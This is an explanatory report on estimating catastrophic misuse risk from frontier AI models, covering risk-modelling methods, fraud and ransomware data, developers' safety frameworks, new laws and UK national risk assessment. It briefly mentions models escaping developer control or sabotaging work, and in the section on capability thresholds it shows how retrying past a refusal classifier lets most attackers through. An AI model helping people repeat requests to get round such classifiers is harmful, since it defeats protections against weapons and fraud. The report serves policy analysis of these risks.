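# Assessing the risk of catastrophic misuse of frontier AI models

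## What does a misuse risk assessment have to estimate?

A misuse risk assessment estimates how much harm people will do by deliberately using an AI model for criminal or destructive purposes, and how likely that harm is. Such assessments concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models can draft letters, explain chemistry homework and write software, so their developers can't list in advance everything a user might ask for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, separates misuse from malfunctions and from the wider effects of AI on society. A chatbot that invents a drug dose has malfunctioned, whereas cloning an executive's voice to order a fraudulent bank transfer is misuse, because the tool worked as it should.

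Misuse that could cause large-scale harm includes biological attacks, cyberattacks and fraud. These have little in common technically, but estimating the risk of any of them involves the same few quantities. Most of those quantities predate modern AI. Engineers used them for nuclear reactors, and terrorism analysts later adapted them.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

The usual starting point is a definition by two consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An analyst answers by writing a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk simply is the whole list:

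R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

One line of an AI misuse risk assessment might describe a criminal gang using a model to write convincing payment requests to company finance departments, and give the probability of this happening and the estimated financial loss.

Critics of an American study of reactor safety objected that no list of scenarios is complete, and Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point. They proposed adding a category called "other" to the list and estimating its probability from the available evidence. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. This fact is more reassuring the longer people have had the means to make such an event happen, so it offers very little reassurance about a model released last month.

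To fill in the likelihood and the damage for a deliberate attack, analysts commonly split them into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Willis, Morral and colleagues at RAND (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, gave each a definition that an analyst can measure:

- Threat is who might attempt an attack, with what intent and capability, and how often. Intent without capability poses no threat, and neither does capability without intent. The RAND measure is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way within a set period.
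- Vulnerability is a weakness in the target or its defences that lets an attempt succeed. Its measure is the probability of damage, given that an attack takes place. A hotel and a fortified military base may face the same chance of a car bomb, and the hotel is still the more vulnerable of the two.
- Consequence is the harm that follows from a successful attack, in deaths, money or disruption. Its measure is the expected size of the damage, given that the attack succeeds.

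Multiplying the three measures gives an expected harm per year, though critics object to multiplying them when attackers watch the defences and adapt. Deaths and dollars need separate estimates, because adding them requires a judgement about what a life is worth. Willis and colleagues leave that judgement to the public and its representatives.

### An invented example

Suppose that criminals attempt one kind of attack on companies 1,000 times a year. Two per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected annual harm is therefore $20 million, from 20 successful attacks. The criminals have no useful help from AI, so this $20 million is the baseline risk.

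Now a capable model becomes available. Attempts rise to 1,500 a year and the success rate to 3%, while the cost of each success stays the same. Forty-five attacks succeed, and the expected harm is $45 million. The extra $25 million is the uplift: the increase in risk that is due to AI. (Writers also use "uplift" for the increase in an attacker's ability, such as the step from 2% to 3%.)

| Case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks | Expected annual harm |
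|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $20 million |
| AI raises attempts only | 1,500 | 2% | 30 | $30 million |
| AI raises success only | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | $30 million |
| AI raises both | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | $45 million |

The middle rows show why it matters which factor an assessor measures. An experimenter who gives volunteers a model and scores their performance may find the rise from 2% to 3% and predict $30 million of harm. That prediction is $15 million too low because the experimenter could not observe how many more people would try, or how much more often.

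*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls a higher chance of success "efficacy uplift" and a larger number of attacks "volume uplift". It also describes "target uplift", the ability to attack richer and better defended victims. If the model in the example also let criminals reach companies that lose $1.5 million per attack, the total would be $67.5 million, more than three times the baseline, although no single factor would have risen by more than half. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempts into two estimates, how many attackers there are and how many attempts each makes in a year. AI could bring in new attackers or help existing ones work faster, and these are different problems for the police.

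The estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. Murray and colleagues measure uplift from attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. Bengio and colleagues define "marginal risk" as the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Suppose that models already on the market have raised the invented figure to $43 million a year, and a new release raises it to $45 million. The marginal risk of the release is $2 million a year, while the uplift from AI as a whole is still $25 million. A developer deciding whether to release the model will want the marginal risk, and a government planning its police budget will want the total uplift. They can easily misunderstand each other if neither states the baseline.

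### What a model can do, whom it helps, and what harm follows

Three claims about dangerous AI each need their own evidence: that a model can do something, that it helps a particular attacker, and that people will come to harm. People often conflate these claims in public debate.

Tests of the model itself provide evidence about its capability. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a recent model outperformed 94% of domain experts at answering questions about troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

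Whether such a model helps a given attacker depends on who the attacker is and what else is available. An expert may learn little from it, and a novice may be unable to act on its answers. Safeguards, the developer's measures against misuse, can also prevent that help by making a model reliably refuse to share dangerous information it could otherwise provide. Researchers measure the help directly with uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with the model and without it, for example with only an internet connection.

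Real-world harm also depends on whether somebody wants to carry out the attack, can get past the obstacles that advice doesn't remove, and can defeat the target's defences. In biology, some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues think that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still hold novices back. A study might find that a model enables a further 10% of science graduates to complete a difficult laboratory task. That result alone isn't enough to estimate how much more likely an epidemic becomes. To do so in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, had to estimate how many such people exist, how many would attempt an attack, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would spread.

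*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A test score is an input to a risk model, and the model's output should be in units of harm and likelihood. The idea goes back to Kaplan and Garrick, who distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from a risk. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner.

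One of the three quantities can be large while another is small. A large uplift produces little harm if it goes to people who have no wish to attack anyone, but even a tiny uplift can matter a great deal where hundreds of thousands of criminals' attempts already succeed each year. Capability scores alone will therefore tend to mislead assessors about which kind of misuse deserves attention first, although they are by far the easiest of the three to collect.

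### Why an average is not enough

Expected annual harm is a convenient measure, but a bad one for some purposes. Suppose an invented disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $20 billion. Its expected harm is 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million a year, which is the same as that of the invented crime before AI.

Losses from the crime are much more predictable from year to year than losses from the disaster. If the criminals' attempts succeed or fail independently, the crime causes losses of between $10 million and $30 million in nearly every year, which companies can budget for. The disaster causes no losses in 999 years out of 1,000, and a thousand times the average annual loss in the remaining year. A compensation fund of $50 million would comfortably cover a typical year of crime but almost none of the losses from the disaster.

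For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula of risk as probability *times* consequence, and preferred probability *and* consequence. Instead of an average, they drew a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. For the crime, the chance of losing more than $10 million in a year is about 99%, and the chance of losing more than $100 million is almost zero. For the disaster, the chance is 0.1% at every level up to $20 billion. Anyone who wants to set a risk threshold, a level of probability and harm that is unacceptable, needs this curve. It is also needed to state the percentage chance that annual damage will exceed a certain sum, as Murray and colleagues aim to do.

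Willis and colleagues used expected values while acknowledging that they often misrepresent rare and extreme events. They did so partly for simplicity and partly because, with so little history to go on, an estimate of the extreme end of the distribution depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. They are right about that dependence, but when most of the expected harm comes from one improbable event, the average depends on the same assumptions, and the reader can no longer see them.

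Righetti's central estimate for epidemics started by lone attackers, without the AI advances he goes on to consider, is about 2,000 expected deaths a year. This average reflects a 0.15% annual chance of an event that might kill anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million people, so in almost every year there would be no deaths from such epidemics.

Rarity also makes uplift hard to detect. Suppose AI multiplies the risk of both the invented crime and the invented disaster by 2.25. Successful crimes rise from 20 a year to 45, and the police notice within months. The annual chance of the disaster rises from 0.1% to 0.225%, but the chance of getting through ten years without one only falls from 99.0% to 97.8%, so counting disasters would not reveal the change.

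### How much the past can tell an assessor

Fraud is one of the well-documented forms of misuse. The *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts almost 3,000 complaints a day and losses above $20 billion for the year. About 453,000 of the complaints concerned cyber-enabled fraud, with losses of more than $17.7 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That averages roughly $39,000 per complaint. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud alone. With this many cases, an analyst can estimate typical losses, follow trends and compare types of scam.

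Even so, the figures leave out quantities that the invented example assumed. People who ignore a scam message seldom report it, so complaints are a poor guide to the number of attempts and hence to the success rate. Bengio and colleagues note that some victims who lose money are too embarrassed to come forward, and they found little systematic data on how often criminals use AI. It may be impossible to separate AI's share from the totals. If AI added 1% to fraud losses, that would be $177 million a year, several times the total in the invented example. But complaints of all kinds to the FBI rose by 17% between 2024 and 2025, and a 1% effect would not be noticeable within a change that large.

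The data on cyberattacks are incomplete in a more damaging way. In 2025 the FBI received just over 3,600 complaints about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Reported losses came to $32.3 million, or around $9,000 a case. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports the bureau's warning that such losses are often understated because many victims leave out downtime, lost business and the cost of repairs. These omissions could easily be larger than the sum reported. The FBI also counts only the incidents that people submit, and CyberScoop points out that an unknown number of victims never report. When the count of attacks rises, AI may have helped the attackers, or defenders may have become better at noticing attacks. Bengio and colleagues found that the available sources rarely allow a confident answer about which explanation is right.

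The baseline risk of a mass-casualty biological attack, before adding any effect of AI, is a matter of judgement because there are almost no past cases. Righetti describes bioterrorism as historically very rare, and the kind of attack he models, an epidemic deliberately started by one person or a very small group, has no precedent. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) named further obstacles to measuring uplift in biology, including uncertain data and the need for hands-on laboratory skill, which written tests measure poorly.

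Kaplan and Garrick thought analysts could still quantify risk when data were missing. They used "frequency" for what an analyst counts in repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence given everything the analyst knows, and they thought analysts had to rely on probability when there was nothing left to count. Murray and colleagues observe that the absence of biological attacks in recent years also puts an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, because even if the true chance of an attack were 5% a year, thirty years without one would occur about 20% of the time. If the chance were 0.15% a year, they would occur about 96% of the time. Thirty years without an attack would therefore be some evidence against the higher figure, but would not come close to ruling it out.

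## What do AI developers assess now, and what does the law require?

When a developer decides whether to release a model, no one outside the company has had a chance to misuse it, so there are no past cases to count. Most large developers therefore test what the model can do and base their safeguards on the results. They describe this process in published policies called frontier safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found twelve companies with such a policy. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published one in December 2026.

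### From a feared harm to a release decision

The vocabulary differs from company to company, but the steps are much the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, is a typical example:

1. The company chooses a harm severe enough to need special treatment. One of Anthropic's choices is an attack with chemical or biological weapons.
2. It describes a threat scenario, including who the attackers are and what they lack. In Anthropic's scenario they have a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and need help with the rest.
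3. It sets a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. Here, a model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help such people to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
4. Staff and outside testers examine the model, using written questions, practical tasks and sometimes trials with volunteers.
5. If the model crosses the threshold, or the testers can't rule that out, the company adds safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
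6. Senior staff decide whether to release the model. At Anthropic the decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Every three to six months the company also publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a similar sequence in the second draft of its voluntary guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), issued in January 2025. NIST also recommends that developers keep collecting information about misuse after release, when they can learn from actual cases.

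### Which harms qualify

Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and does not specify a number of deaths. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The higher of these covers novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if it can replace scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The other two thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, and there is no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

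OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each category has a High threshold, for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical threshold, for models that could open up unprecedented ones. This version dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

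The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets misuse thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for harmful manipulation. Several refer to additional harm on a "severe" scale without giving a figure.

DeepSeek assesses cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company places a model in one of three tiers for each area by comparing it with other companies' models. DeepSeek may publish the weights of a model that is weaker than the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. In the highest tier, DeepSeek won't publish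 the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below certain red lines. Testers must also examine the model without the safeguards on DeepSeek's own service, since anyone who downloads it can run it without them.

According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy refers to red lines in the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI. In the first version, from 2025, the two organisations analysed each risk by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. For a fraud scenario, the environment might be a model with access to an email account, the threat source a criminal gang, and the capability skill at imitating a company director. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's website, lists external malicious actors as the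 threat source for all misuse. An assessor who uses this method has to consider the attacker and the setting as well as the model. The method only produces a scenario, so someone still has to estimate how often the gang will attempt the fraud.

None of the four developers has a threshold for fraud. Google DeepMind's and DeepSeek's manipulation categories overlap with it, because scams are a form of manipulation, but neither company defines a threshold in terms of money lost. OpenAI's criteria for a tracked category help explain the omission. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Criminals were already defrauding people on a huge scale in 2021, and the losses build up through hundreds of thousands of separate cases. Developers generally deal with fraud through usage policies and account monitoring,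 which can stop individual criminals but don't require anyone to estimate the total harm.

### What a capability threshold leaves out

A capability threshold doesn't measure how much risk a model adds. Suppose a model crosses a threshold by raising the success rate of some attack from 2% to 3%, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The model adds $10 million to the annual harm if criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and $1 billion if they make 100,000, but the test result is the same in both cases. Touzet and colleagues had this difference between capability and risk in mind when they described capabilities as sources of risk.

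The threshold also doesn't show how much of the risk a safeguard removes. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of harmful requests. If every criminal gives up after one refusal, the classifier removes 90% of the extra harm. If every criminal tries ten times and the classifier's mistakes are independent, about 65% of them will get an answer, and the classifier removes only around a third. The right figure depends on how attackers behave when a model refuses, which tests of the model's abilities can't measure.

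The alternative is a risk threshold. A company might decide that it will not accept more than a 1% chance per year of its model adding $100 million to criminals' takings. To check a release against this limit, it would have to estimate attempts, success rates, losses and the effect of its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of threshold. The developer would first state the risk it will tolerate, then use a risk model to work out which capability should trigger which safeguards and how well those safeguards have to perform.

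Developers start with capabilities partly because they can test a model before it harms anyone, and the test needs no history of attacks. Anthropic (2026), explaining its rewrite of the policy that February, described the original thresholds as a way to prepare for risks that didn't yet exist. It also wanted to make safeguards a requirement for launching a model, so that its staff would build them in time. Anthropic says this worked. The company developed better classifiers to meet its standard for chemical and biological risks, and put the full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025.

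Another original hope was that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. This largely didn't happen because the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. The company supported a laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

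OpenAI ran into a similar difficulty with cyberattacks. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version that it rates Critical for cybersecurity. Crossing a threshold therefore does not prevent release if the company judges its safeguards good enough, so the decision to release depends on how it makes that judgement.

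As written, Anthropic's early policy was stricter than its 2026 policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The 2026 policy requires such a delay only in certain circumstances, for example when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors with a highly capable model. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones determine the pace of development. In exchange, the policy requires Risk Reports to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says on its website that these reports "quantify risk", but the policy doesn't require a number.

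The same argument gives developers a reason to measure only the marginal risk of each release. DeepSeek does this in its lower tiers, where the baseline is whatever competitors have already published. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, which may look negligible each time, the total risk rises by 63%. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role.

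### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

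They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore make up much of their shortfall by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made. But for risk analysis, copying the best practice would give only 39%, the lowest of the four groups, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check. Most also scored close to zero on searching for risks that nobody had yet identified.

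These scores are for written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. A low score is weak evidence of how dangerous a company's models are. SaferAI also develops quantitative risk models of the kind its criteria reward, so a developer who thinks such numbers are premature would dispute the criteria. The finding about risk tolerance is harder to dismiss, because anyone can check that the documents state no limit. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

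### Legal duties and definitions

The EU AI Act treats large-scale misuse as one kind of "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and significantly affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, including by simulated attack, and assess and reduce the systemic risks.

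Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, they must model how the harm could occur and estimate its probability and severity. This is much closer than a capability test to a risk assessment in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. However, the Code accepts purely qualitative estimates and requires signatories to define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities.

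California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the website TensorFeed. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, including their thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities. They must also publish a summary of the assessment before releasing a new frontier model. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

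SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's control, or carries out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. Those crimes include theft by false pretences, a form of fraud.

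Very little real fraud would qualify. The FBI's total for cyber-enabled fraud in 2025 is far above the threshold, but the average complaint involved only about $39,000. A gang that used a model only to write its scam messages would fall outside the definition however much it stole, because people would be directing the crime. So would a cyberattack that human hackers direct with a model's help, for the same reason.

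New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and set its threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The New York act takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

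| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | No figure | No figure |
| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | $1 billion or more |

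Companies have responded by keeping separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's law and the EU's, and it defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The $1 billion figure is less than a hundredth of the financial damage that counts as severe in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. A forecast that a model is unlikely to cause "catastrophic" harm is hard to interpret unless the forecaster states which definition it uses.

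### Safety cases and outside review

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Operators have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft. For misuse, a developer can argue that the model cannot give attackers significant help, or that it could but the safeguards will prevent it. Anthropic's trouble with the biology tests shows why the first argument gets harder as models improve. The second requires evidence of how well the safeguards hold up against people who repeatedly try to get around them, which a capability threshold does not address.

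OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treated full safety cases as an aspiration, because the new abilities that emerge with each generation of models make it hard to match the rigour of aviation. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. The company also disclosed that it had held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model to allow more time to meet its standards. Both documents are mostly about containing models and keeping them from acting against their developers' wishes, and neither sets a limit on the harm customers might do with a model.

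Outsiders have only a limited role in checking such judgements. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether the risk was acceptable. Its policy requires a fuller external review, with published findings, only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. A model that crosses only the weapons thresholds doesn't trigger this requirement, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review of any Risk Report. Anthropic calls external review an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

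## How do governments rate malicious risks in national assessments?

Governments have to compare dangers as different as floods and terrorist attacks, including some kinds of attack that have never happened. A national risk assessment puts them on common scales so that ministers and emergency planners can decide what to prepare for. Britain's full version, the National Security Risk Assessment, is secret. Businesses and voluntary organisations use a public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

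### From a department's concern to a score

Every risk has an owner, usually a government department, which must estimate its likelihood and impact. An internal guide to an earlier edition, published as evidence by the Covid-19 Inquiry, shows how the UK government decided which risks to include. The general test was evidence that the event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. A deliberate attack, even one without precedent, could also qualify if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable to it.

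The owner then describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the 2026 register's pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen makes half the population ill. Every department uses a reasonable worst case, rather than the most likely outcome, so that they are all equally pessimistic and nobody compares a mild flood with a severe cyberattack. Planners also assume that a country prepared for the worst plausible case can cope with milder ones.

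Next, the owner scores the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international relations and the environment. Public behaviour includes outrage, and security includes the strain on police and armed forces. The overall impact score, which runs from 1 to 5, depends mainly on the most severe of these consequences.

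Likelihood, the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period, also gets a score from 1 to 5. The table gives the likelihood bands, along with the deaths and costs that the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) used to illustrate each impact score. The two scores are separate, so a very unlikely disaster can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
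|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Experts from industry, universities, charities and local services then challenge the owner's work. They add missing information, point out uncertainties and look for inconsistent impact scores. For the 2023 edition, separate groups reviewed subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023).

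Both scores have a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis, and outside events that could change the score. On the chart for each risk, lines extending from a dot show the uncertainty. A department with poor evidence can still give a score, as long as it admits that the score could easily be wrong.

### One likelihood for a deliberate attack

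A government can estimate the likelihood of a flood from rainfall records and computer models. For a malicious risk, the UK government's analysts weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and express the result as a single percentage. RAND classes intent and capability as parts of threat, so in its terms the UK likelihood score combines threat and vulnerability, while the impact score covers consequence. The likelihood score is the chance that an attack will happen and do the damage described in the scenario, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody will attempt one.

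Suppose analysts see a 10% chance that a group will attempt an attack within two years, and a 30% chance that the attempt would succeed. Multiplying these gives the scenario a 3% chance of happening, which scores 3. The published British method contains no such formula, whereas the US government's bioterrorism assessments have calculated risk from numerical probabilities. British analysts use data and expert judgement to balance the three factors, so two teams with the same intelligence could reach different answers. Outsiders also can't tell whether a score is low because few people want to attack, because would-be attackers lack the ability or because defences are strong, and a change in each would call for a different response.

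Analysts express the result using the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment yardstick, which assigns percentages to words such as "unlikely" so that everyone in government uses them in the same way. The yardstick's ranges don't match the register's scores. A score of 5 covers everything from "unlikely" (25–35%) to "almost certain" (95% or more), while the yardstick has only one phrase, "remote chance", for anything up to 5%, a range the register divides into three scores. An unprecedented mass-casualty attack would probably fall in that range, so the phrase alone wouldn't show which of the three scores it should get.

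The government assesses malicious risks over two years and all other risks over five, because attackers' plans and methods can change much faster than the weather or the reliability of a dam. Using different periods is sensible for planning but complicates comparisons. An attack with a 4% chance over two years and a flood with a 4% chance over five both score 3, although the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year. At the same annual rate, the attack's chance over five years would be almost 10%, and it would score 4.

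### What a risk matrix can hide

The UK government plots both scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. In the 2026 matrix, it places cyberattacks at 5–25% likelihood and "moderate" impact (a score of 3). Planners can use the matrix to compare dozens of risks at a glance, but each cell covers a wide range. For example, counting only deaths, the cell for risks that score 3 on both scales ranges from a 1% chance of 41 deaths (0.41 expected deaths) to a 5% chance of 200 deaths (10 expected deaths, about 24 times as many).

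The matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. A 1.1% chance of 210 deaths and a 4.9% chance of 190 deaths get the same likelihood score, but the first scores 4 for impact and the second only 3, even though the second has four times as many expected deaths. The matrix can also misrepresent changes over time. A risk that rises from 6% to 20% stays in its column, while one that rises from 4% to 6% moves up a column.

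The highest impact score, 5, has no upper limit, so an attack that killed 2,000 people would score the same as a pandemic that killed 200,000. The difference matters a great deal when deciding how much to spend on preventing catastrophes, though it may not matter to emergency planners, since either event would need a full national response.

Secrecy also makes the ratings less informative, because the UK government groups some sensitive risks and plots the average of their scores. For example, if one attack in a group would kill five people and another would kill 5,000, their impact scores would be 1 and 5. The average score of 3 corresponds to between 41 and 200 deaths, although the average number of deaths is about 2,500. In the 2025 edition, the likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3, but the public could not tell which kind of attack had become less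 likely because the score was an average of several scenarios.

Finally, a scale that rates the likelihood of something happening "at least once" is no use for crimes that happen every day. A fraud that succeeds once in two years and one that succeeds 100,000 times would both score 5 for likelihood, because both would be certain to happen.

### Why the government treats AI as a chronic risk

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete emergencies such as a bombing or a flood. The government separately assesses chronic risks, which are continuing pressures that erode security or prosperity. For the 2023 edition, it moved serious and organised crime to the chronic category. The Cabinet Office says this crime costs the UK at least £37 billion a year. A single event that expensive would get the highest economic score, but these losses come from a huge number of offences. Fraud is also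 classed as a chronic risk, so the register's matrix leaves out the form of misuse with the most past cases to learn from.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, includes AI among its 26 chronic risks and explains that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for risks that are lasting and affect whole systems. Officials reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect one another. This approach suits AI in one respect, because a technology that could change many risks at once has no single worst-case scenario. But it produces descriptions of what might happen, with no number to compare against the risk of a flood or a bombing. One example for businesses describes how AI-designed ransomware could cause more and worse attacks while firms struggle to hire enough security staff,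 but it doesn't estimate how likely this is.

UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a written question on whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, answered in February that the 2025 register referred to AI's challenges as a chronic risk and that the separate analysis also covered them.

Although AI is classified as a chronic risk, it can still affect the scores of acute risks. At every update, the UK government requires risk owners to provide evidence of how chronic risks appear in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. Its example is that AI can make cyberattacks faster and more efficient by automating their launch, and that it lets less skilled attackers carry them out. The owner of a cyber risk would have to consider whether these changes raise attackers' capability enough to alter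 the likelihood score.

This obligation is useful because it makes somebody responsible for considering AI in each case. But the guide does not require owners to give a separate baseline score, so nobody can calculate uplift from the scores. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 6% to 20%, the likelihood score would stay at 4. If the score did rise, the public would not know how much of the increase came from AI and how much from a hostile government's change of plans.

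### What the critics wanted, and what changed

In January 2021 the government commissioned engineers to review the method it had used in 2019. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reports that the review drew on more than 130 people and organisations involved in the process. Some of them thought that assessing such different risks together was like "comparing apples and oranges".

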